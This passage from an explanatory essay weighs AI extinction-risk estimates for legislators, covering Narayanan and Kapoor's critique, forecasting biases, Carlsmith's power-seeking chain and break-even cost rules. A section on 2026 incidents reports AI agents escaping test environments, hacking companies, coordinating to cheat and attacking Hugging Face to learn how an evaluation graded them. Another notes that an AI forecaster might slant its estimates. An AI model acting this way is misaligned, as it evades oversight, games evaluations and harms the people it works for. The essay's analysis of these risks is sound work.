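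Bayesians can also describe ignorance without a new theory. One expert might say 25% and expect no research to change it. Another might see a one-in-four chance that the right figure is 97% and a three-in-four chance that it is 1%, which also averages 25%. If members have to vote today and can't revisit the decision, the two experts give them the same advice. If members can wait or pay for a study, the second expert gives them a much better reason to. Lohn objects that such distributions impose a structure that experts can rarely justify, and the second expert would struggle to explain why the two possible figures are 97% and 1%.

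## The argument that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy

Lohn's complaint that experts can rarely justify the structure of their estimates applies to ordinary probabilities too. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have built a case against using them in policy on similar grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, don't object to forecasting AI risk as research, and they accept that a unique event can have a probability. They argue that nobody has given governments a good reason to believe any particular figure. The argument has five premises:

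1. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory or a record of good judgment.
2. No past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to supply a frequency.
3. No theory is good enough to supply the probability instead.
4. Nobody can check a forecaster's judgment about extinction.
5. A state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons that they could not reasonably reject.

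Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these estimates as a basis for restricting AI development. They don't conclude that governments should do nothing, and they say better evidence could in theory change their view.

### Past frequencies and theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a set of past cases that forecasters call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that using a different reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. In an example from Tetlock, an analyst could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these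 shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the main unknowns.

No large asteroid has hit Earth in recorded history, but scientists can still use physics to estimate the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI catastrophe. Some researchers predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as the brain. Even a correct prediction wouldn't show whether people would lose control of such AI.

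One reader of the essay pointed out another difference. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them, and the risk from climate change by assuming nobody cuts emissions to prevent it. A similar scenario for AI, with no safety work, is hard to describe because companies need their systems to follow instructions to sell them.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that many serious risks lack a good reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and she cites the analyst James Acton, who compared forecasting their next use to predicting the 2024 US election from the contests before 1804. Governments still have to judge whether a war might escalate. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* adds that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, funded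 its forecasting tournaments to find better ways of predicting unique events.

Hickman's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance on December 15, 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. In the same weeks, press reports and officials used phrases such as "probably won't" and "distinct possibility", which are much harder to compare. This is a good argument for using numbers, but the invasion was easier to forecast than AI extinction. States have invaded their neighbours many times, forecasters could follow news of the military build-up, and the outcome was known within three months.

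A better reply to the premises about frequencies and theory is that they would rule out too much. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 estimates for 13 kinds of existential hazard. Two of them, both for the risk that laboratory research on influenza starts a pandemic, come from the same simple model but differ by a factor of more than ten million. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 without an agreed probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a funding pause needs less justification than a ban on building AI, but then their argument depends in large part on how burdensome the measure is.

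### Judgment that nobody can check

Without frequencies or a theory, forecasters rely on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the results little better than guesses. Wright (2026) makes the criticism more bluntly in a headline, *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The written reasons for the forecasts included few quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wiped out humanity.

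A good record on other questions doesn't settle whose judgment to trust, partly because exaggerating tiny risks barely affects a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it, while the second reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

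These figures are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, and luck affects their scores much more than the difference between them does. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic rule. If every event has a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. To identify a forecaster who never gives a probability below 0.1%, an organiser would need about 10,000 questions on events rarer than that. A large tournament on rare events could therefore expose some exaggeration, but its questions would still have to be about something other than extinction.

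The defenders' best-known reply is that a legislature can't avoid judging the probability. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates already assume these risks are big enough to matter, but that people rarely say what probability they are assuming. He acknowledges that experts and forecasters "might both be wrong", but says readers can use the published estimates to explain whether they are more or less worried than those groups, and why.

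Hickman says that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on unstated probabilities themselves. Her objection to their use of "negligible" is a little unfair, because they were describing policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk, and Hickman reasonably asks by how much. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which puts their own limit for the term at about 0.015%.

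The reply also has a limit, because a vote implies only a range of probabilities. A member who cares only about the average outcome and votes against the $10 billion measure in the earlier example must put the probability of catastrophe below 1%, but the figure could be 0.9% or one in a billion. A member who refuses to give a number is therefore hiding a range, and disclosing it would not make it accurate.

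There is better evidence that numbers convey information that words lose. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that replacing the numbers in 888,328 forecasts about world politics with a few broad categories made the forecasts less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the most accurate forecasters lost the most accuracy. Friedman said that precision helped especially with very rare events such as mass atrocities. However, the forecasting tournaments studied asked about few such events, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

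### Reasons a state can defend in public

Narayanan and Kapoor take their premise about public reasons from political philosophy, which is that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The ban would burden companies and researchers who depend on such models, and a government would have to explain why a speculative risk justifies that burden. Citing an expert's estimate of 10% would not explain it, because the expert may be guessing.

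The simplest objection is that an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high. If a committee rejects the tournament's 3%, it goes back to whatever it believed before, which needn't be zero. In a comment, a reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor how they could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if forecasts are so unreliable. The reader added that policies should also help on balance if the risk turns out to be high.

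Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this in a footnote, where they acknowledge that forecasters may underestimate the risk but say that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to make the case, but it doesn't help estimate the risk, and it treats leaving developers alone as neutral. Someone who expects AI to kill them would say that allowing its development also imposes a controversial belief, that the danger is small, on people who reject it.

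*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* defends acting on weak evidence. It holds that urgent research and precautions are warranted if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, someone will develop a technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. It doesn't specify the precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask where the 1% comes from. They also warn of a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. If extinction counts as a nearly infinite loss, any probability above zero would make preventing it the top priority, and the same reasoning would apply to any equally frightening story about aliens.

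That warning applies to someone who relies on a one-in-a-billion chance, but much less to someone who believes the risk is 5% and counts only people alive today. The proposed policy also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that less burdensome measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, need less justification than restrictions on development. Their premise about public reasons is therefore a strong objection to a ban that rests on p(doom) alone, but a weak one to a reporting requirement or a research budget.

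### Why unprecedented events are hard to estimate

The choice of reference class can determine an expert's estimate before they consider any evidence about AI. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that killed 10% had a rate of about 0.2% a year, which would give a 14% chance of at least one by 2100. This is close to the LEAP experts' 15% for a catastrophe from any cause if AI progress is rapid. But the 85 catastrophes in the full list were wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and none was an accident with a technology that escaped its makers' control. Better records of recent centuries may also explain part of the apparent rise in catastrophes in the 1500s and 1900s.

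A committee that looks instead at feared technologies has no past extinctions to count. One common rule for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of the event in the next case at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* cases without it. If the committee counts 20 feared technologies, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 4.5%. If it counts 200, the chance is 0.5%. The ninefold difference comes entirely from the choice of what to count, not from any fact about AI.

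The absence of past human extinctions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Beard and colleagues explain that nobody would be alive to observe such an extinction, so people would see an unbroken record of survival even if the danger had been high.

Critics of AI risk also have to choose a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI is not normal technology* objects that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI continues the pattern of past technologies. Under a good procedure, a committee can ask experts to make estimates from several reference classes and explain how they weighted them, but the answers won't establish which class is right.

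Estimates also tend to rise when a question lists the ways an event could happen, because the list reminds people of causes they might have overlooked. Psychologists call this unpacking. In a 1994 experiment by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, students put the chance that a random death has natural causes at 58% on average. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Unpacking may explain why the AI Impacts question about losing control of AI drew higher estimates than the broader versions.

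The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament don't show an obvious effect. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement lists their median probabilities of extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. These add up to less than half of their 1% for extinction from any cause. This is only weak evidence that they avoided the effect, because medians don't have to add up and the list leaves out some causes.

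Unpacking can also lower an estimate of catastrophe if the question lists the ways humanity could survive. An organiser can reduce the problem by asking half the panel to estimate the total probability and the other half to estimate the probability of each part, then showing everyone the difference. This doesn't show whether the estimates for the parts are too high or the estimates of the total are too low.

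Very small probabilities cause further errors, even among people who work with forecasts. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts extinction at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures contradict each other, because the attack route alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Software could catch such mistakes while an expert is answering. Examples of rare events can also help, but the tournament's survey of the public suggests that they may lower answers by a huge factor, and nobody knows which format brings people closer to the truth.

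Narayanan and Kapoor describe another problem with small numbers that is less serious than they think. If a forecaster considers 0.01% and 1% equally likely to be the right figure, scoring rules reward an answer of 0.505%, the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a reason to expect inflated estimates, since the forecaster's "true belief" might be closer to the median of a wide range. But for someone with those beliefs, 0.505% is the probability of catastrophe, and a legislature would need that figure to calculate expected deaths.

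Experts who rely on the same sources add much less information than their number suggests. If *n* experts are equally good and each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as informative as that of this many independent experts:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors of the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' extinction question had a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, the group would be equivalent to about ten independent researchers, or to two if the correlation were 0.5. Nobody has measured the real correlation, because that would require knowing the errors.

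Narayanan and Kapoor worry mostly about the AI safety community, where people read and repeat the same arguments. They also expect later forecasters to anchor on published medians, which would narrow the range of estimates without adding knowledge. Sceptical forecasters have shared sources too, since most of the sceptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters, who often learn the same methods. A committee can ask experts to list the evidence behind their figures and look for people who learned about AI in different ways, but it can't find many informed people who haven't met the main arguments.

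### Incentives to raise or lower an estimate

Many critics suspect that AI companies benefit from frightening estimates. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, links the September warnings to the coming share offerings and complains that "AI" is too vague to identify a hazard. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the extinction story comes from the industry. The suspected motives include making the product seem powerful, distracting people from present harms and winning rules that only large companies can meet.

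Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects all three. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also cites the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, which covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. (This isn't clearly an increase, because the share in 2023 reached 51.4% in one version of the question.)

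This is good evidence against a deliberate marketing plot, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be insincere. They think that people who already believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Once in these fields, they may find that giving a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Someone who was worried in 2013 and later founded an AI company fits this account well. People who leave to campaign against AI may also gain attention by giving high estimates, even if leaving cost them money.

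Other incentives push estimates down. A company that wants customers and light regulation benefits from low estimates, and Alexander mentions that LeCun's AI company is worth $3 billion. Experts may also fear looking foolish. Beard and colleagues found that Martin Hellman openly selected his evidence when estimating the risk of nuclear war so that he would not seem "alarmist". Gowers says he avoided studying the risk from AI because he was afraid of the moral responsibilities he might have to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a stake, since they publish a newsletter named after their view that AI is a normal technology.

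In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) adds that forecasters can build a reputation without being accurate. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, heavily advertised the predictions that came true. Extinction forecasters risk even less embarrassment, since humanity's survival wouldn't prove a 10% estimate wrong.

A committee can require experts to declare their shareholdings, employers and campaign work, and it can collect estimates anonymously so that no expert gains from giving a dramatic figure. Neither step removes the effect of who chose to enter the field. Nobody can work out from a declared interest how much to correct an estimate either, so a committee could not justify, for example, halving the figure given by a witness who owns shares.

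### What the incidents of 2026 changed

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay in 2024, there were few real cases of AI systems escaping control. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies. Hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

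Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They now want legal liability for the companies and urgent work on controlling agents. But they say the incidents support their claim that AI's dangers will emerge gradually, because the agents attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

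Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) see the same summer as a step toward the catastrophe predicted in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an article of the same name marking a year since the book, they emphasise that groups of agents repeatedly organised themselves, acquired resources and coordinated to cheat. Both sides can fit the incidents into what they already believed, so the evidence does not yet show whose judgment is better.

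The premise about past frequencies is weaker than it was in 2024, though, because there are now records of AI agents disobeying restrictions. A committee can ask how often this happens, how long it takes people to notice, and which precautions would have stopped it. Beard and colleagues describe Gordon Woo's proposal to study near misses by asking what would have happened if some detail had been different. Such studies could improve estimates for the next few years and for similar systems.

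Extrapolating from these incidents to extinction is much harder. Harford sees some promise in smaller losses, because people can observe them and may learn from them about larger ones. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

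It is hard to know how quickly AI accidents become rarer as they get worse. Suppose that accidents killing at least 50 people happened once a year. If every hundredfold increase in deaths makes an accident ten times rarer, one that kills 800 million people would happen about once in 4,000 years. If it makes the accident a hundred times rarer, one that kills 800 million would happen about once in 16 million years. Thousands of observations and the laws of physics help determine the rate of decline for asteroids, but nothing comparable exists for AI. A system capable of killing everyone might also behave differently from one that breaks out of a test to learn how it is being graded.

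Experts could make later incidents more informative by saying in advance how such incidents would change their estimates. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (2024) and produced 75 forecasting questions for this purpose. If experts answered such questions beforehand, it would be harder for both sides to treat the same event as confirmation. The LEAP panel's latest risk forecasts closed on June 10, 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so asking the panel the same questions again would show how far the incidents have changed its estimates.

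## Breaking a catastrophe estimate into steps

Two experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same AI incident, and their overall probabilities of catastrophe won't show why. An analyst can learn more by listing the events that would have to happen before the catastrophe and asking the experts for the probability of each. Nuclear engineers first did this on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the risk of a severe reactor accident from the probabilities of smaller failures.

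Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events. If a bill has a 50% chance of getting out of committee, and an 80% chance of passing once it is out, its overall chance of passing is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. For a longer chain of events:

probability of the whole chain = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ if *A*₁) × P(*A*₃ if *A*₁ and *A*₂) × …

LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress split the question once in this way, but a chain can have many steps.

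### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known chain for AI. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help them. He asked how likely such systems are to seek power against their makers' intentions and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The table shows his figures beside those of a group of superforecasters who answered the same questions in 2023.

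| Step | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| Serious harm: some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
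| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: this loss drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The final product, about 5%, is not a probability of extinction, since people could lose power and survive. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think more likely. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. An expert who thought that AI progress had since settled the questions of capability and incentives would drop those two steps, and multiplying Carlsmith's other four figures would then give 9.9%.

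Open Philanthropy published the figures of 12 reviewers. Their totals ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median was just under 3%. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would be possible (75%), but he gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. Those two differences by themselves would make his total 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's.

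The superforecasters put the whole chain at 1%. They gave higher figures than Carlsmith for each of the first three steps, so a committee that saw only the total could wrongly assume that they doubted AI would become so capable. Their figures imply a 42% chance that the world reaches the point where such systems exist and safe ones are much harder to build, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. From there, Carlsmith's figures imply a 25% chance of catastrophe and the superforecasters' imply 0.5%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters mostly disagree about whether people would stop the systems in time.

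The superforecasters' combined figures for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, not 1%. The product of a group's typical answers to each step can differ from its typical total, so an analyst should multiply each expert's own estimates for the steps before combining the results across experts.

### How a chain can mislead

The product covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound because someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI they control. One reviewer, Eli Lifland, gave 30% for Carlsmith's route and 35–40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. A single step in the chain can also obscure a risk that recurs. If people have a 95% chance of containing each of 20 dangerous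 systems, and the outcomes are independent, they have only a 36% chance of containing them all.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that is "much too low". He would instead list what has to go right for humanity to survive. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 60%, its probability is about 5%. But if survival requires six things to go right, each with a probability of 90%, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. An expert might find both sets of probabilities reasonable, much as people in the unpacking experiments gave different totals for the same event. Carlsmith rewrote his argument in terms of survival and got the same answer, but he had deliberately kept his figures consistent, so this was a weak test.

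Experts can also forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of six steps has a 70% probability if it is hard and 10% if it is easy. Each step alone then has a probability of 40%, and multiplying six of those gives 0.4%. The correct answer is 5.9%, about fourteen times higher, because the difficulty of control affects every step. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, and the probability of the next step should rise from 40% to 62.5%. Carlsmith warns that people find it difficult to imagine learning that the earlier steps happened, and so may treat the steps as less connected than they are.

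Adding steps also tends to lower the total, because people are reluctant to call anything 99% certain. Someone who gives 90% to every step reaches 53% with six steps and 28% with twelve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, worried about it and gave a total of 65%, although his six answers multiply to 44%.

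Using fewer steps is only a partial solution, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. People may also assign each step too high a probability, since a detailed story makes the next event easy to picture. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own argument, which seemed to him "a very specific way things could go". When he entered low and high figures for every step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

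A committee could test for these errors by giving different experts different versions of the question, such as one that divides the catastrophe into three steps, one that divides it into six, and one that lists conditions for survival. If the overall probabilities differ greatly between versions, the question's format accounts for much of the estimate.

### Putting a distribution on each step

A single figure for each step also hides how unsure people are about that step. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, tries to correct this. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a chain like Carlsmith's but assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from AI outside human control.

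Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how likely it is that alien civilisations exist. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers together, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow got the headline figure of 1.6% by applying the logarithmic pool to all 5,000 products. The ordinary mean of the same products was 9.65%.

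A chain of two steps shows why the mean can be so much higher than most of the totals. Suppose each step is equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%:

| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 3% | 33% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 3% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 33% | 10.89% |

Three of the four products are below 1%, but their mean is 3.24%. A single low answer makes a product small, however high the other answers are, because multiplying by even 100% doesn't increase the product.

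Froolow concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and that most experts overestimate the danger nearly tenfold. The first claim assumes that the spread of opinion in a small survey matches the real uncertainty, which Froolow admits is a weakness. The second claim doesn't follow even if the first is true. Someone who believes the table above should still act today on the mean, 3.24%. They should use the distribution to decide what to study, because research that showed which row is correct could move the estimate below 0.1% or above 10%.

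The results also depend heavily on the assumption that answers to different steps are independent. Random picking mixes an optimist's answer to one step with a pessimist's answer to the next. Suppose one expert gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If the computer mixes their answers, the mean falls to 2.6%.

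The effect was smaller but still large in Froolow's survey, where the mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3% when Froolow kept each person's answers together instead of mixing them across people. Mixing would be justified if people were consistently pessimistic or optimistic by temperament, but it removes real information if they are consistent because they hold a coherent view of how hard AI is to control. Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

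### Modelling a cyberattack step by step

Some researchers now build chains for smaller disasters, where they can measure more of the steps. A model by Steve Barrett and colleagues covers cyberattacks that use AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe how it works. The analysts divide an attack into steps using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques and estimate the risk without AI from historical data. Experts then look at an AI system's scores on two hacking tests and estimate how much it would change the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage. A computer draws repeatedly from the range of expert answers to produce a range for the expected damage per year:

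expected damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make ten attacks a year, the three steps of an attack succeed 50%, 40% and 25% of the time, and a successful attack costs $2 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the three success rates to 60%, 50% and 35%, the expected damage more than doubles, to $210 million, although no single rate rises by more than ten percentage points.

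Barrett and colleagues found that AI made every type of attack they studied more dangerous. In some cases it let attackers do new things, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part. A legislature would need different measures for each of these effects.

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to identify what such models still lack. Most of the models assume the steps are independent, which is rarely justified because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections quickly becomes difficult as quantities are added, since five quantities have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The models also cover only some of the ways an attack could happen, so many of their results may be lower bounds. They are therefore useful for comparing protective measures but are poor evidence that a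 system is safe.

Researchers can check some of the steps in a catastrophe estimate, though not the final figure. In an uplift study, for instance, they give novices a hacking task with or without AI and compare the results, which tests the experts' estimate of how much AI helps. Standard tests of AI systems are less useful because they can show that a system has a skill but don't measure how often criminals would use it or how well defenders would respond. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models on different assumptions. Two models might disagree about the annual damage but still rank the same protective measure first, and that ranking may be all a committee needs.

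### AI systems in place of experts

A detailed model needs hundreds of estimates, and few people know both AI and the relevant field well. Barrett and colleagues therefore also tried using language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues report promising studies in which the AI estimates correlated closely with human estimates or known answers. But correlation with human experts doesn't establish accuracy. An AI that always gave ten times the human figure would correlate with it perfectly, and the human figure might be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also cite studies that found AI estimates of cyber risk to be coherent and plausible but not proven accurate, and that found inconsistent answers from different language models.

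Asking one language model the same question many times doesn't create a panel of independent experts. If the errors of ten simulated experts have a correlation of 0.9, together they provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. AI systems also have an unusual conflict of interest, because they resemble the systems they are assessing. A capable system that recognised the purpose of the questions might slant its answers. For a legislature, AI estimates are most useful for finding gaps and contradictions in a draft risk model before human experts spend time on it.

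### Matching evidence and laws to steps

Carlsmith's chain is much harder to test than a cyberattack, but parts of it can still be measured. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a similar argument differently and makes it a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can test for now. The table suggests evidence and a kind of law relevant to each of Carlsmith's steps.

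| Step | Evidence that would help | What remains a judgment | Law that could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Performance on tests and real work | Whether these skills would bring power outside a test | Limits on training the most capable systems |
| Incentives | Sales of AI agents compared with simpler tools | Whether buyers would accept safer but less useful products | Liability for harm |
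| Alignment difficulty | How often systems break rules, including when they don't expect a test | Whether more capable systems will behave the same way | Research funding, safety tests before release |
| Serious harm | The number and size of incidents, and how long people take to notice them | How much rarer incidents become as they get worse | Licences, incident reporting |
| Disempowerment | Exercises in which people try to contain or shut down AI systems | How governments and companies would respond in a real crisis | Emergency shutdown powers |
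| Catastrophe | Very little | How bad a future without human control would be | None |

If a committee has time to investigate only one step, disempowerment is a good choice. Carlsmith's figure for it was eight times the superforecasters', the largest gap between them on any step. In Froolow's survey, it was also the step on which the 14 self-described experts (75.9%) differed most from the whole group (57.0%). Using the experts' figure for this step alone would raise the group's total estimate from 18.7% to 24.9%, closing more than half the gap with the experts' total of 29.6%. Froolow overstates the effect by attributing almost all of the gap to this step.

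Breaking an estimate into steps also makes testimony about a bill easier to question. A witness who opposes a licensing law may think that AI is unlikely to cause serious harm, that licences wouldn't prevent the harm, or that people could contain the damage anyway. Each objection concerns a different probability, and members can ask the witness to state it.

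## From a probability to a decision on a bill

A member who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone can still reasonably vote against an AI safety bill, because the bill might cost a great deal and barely reduce that risk. The vote depends on how much the bill would reduce the risk and at what cost.

### The break-even rule

On average, a measure is worth its cost if:

baseline probability × proportional reduction × loss > cost

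The baseline probability is the chance of catastrophe without the measure, and the proportional reduction is the share of that chance the measure removes. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $3.3 quadrillion. US agencies assess safety rules using similar values per life, which they base on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

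A measure that cuts the risk by a relative 1% (from 3% to 2.97%, for example) breaks even at a baseline risk of about 0.03% if it costs $10 billion, and about 3% if it costs $1 trillion. The table gives the break-even baseline for other combinations.

| Cost | Cuts the risk by 0.1% | Cuts the risk by 1% | Cuts the risk by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| $100 billion | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
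| $1 trillion | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |

Most published estimates of extinction justify the $10 billion measure with the 1% reduction. The superforecasters' 0.38% is over twelve times the break-even figure, so the measure would be worth its cost even if they overestimated the risk twelvefold. At $1 trillion, Hubinger's 10% is high enough to justify the measure, the AI experts' 3% is almost exactly at the break-even point, and the superforecasters' figure is far too low. A measure that would work only until 2030 has to be judged against forecasts for 2030, and the superforecasters' 0.0001% for that year wouldn't justify even $10 billion.

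The same method works for a decision to restrict research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates that biological catastrophes would have to kill an additional 0.16% of people a year to cancel out the benefits of science. That is about 77 times the rate that the 2022 tournament's superforecasters expected and four times the rate that its experts expected. A committee can use this result without trusting either group completely, because it shows how far off their forecasts would have to be for the harms to cancel out the benefits.

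The 1% reduction is the least certain number in the calculation. Researchers survey hundreds of experts about how likely a catastrophe is, but almost never ask them how much a particular bill would change that likelihood. A bill could even raise the risk. If a licensing law has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 2% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1%, perhaps by driving development to a less careful country, the average reduction is only 0.8%.

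The calculation also leaves out future generations and everyone outside the United States, so it may understate the measure's value. But it understates the drawbacks too, because it omits any benefits of AI that the measure would delay or prevent.

### How much economists would spend

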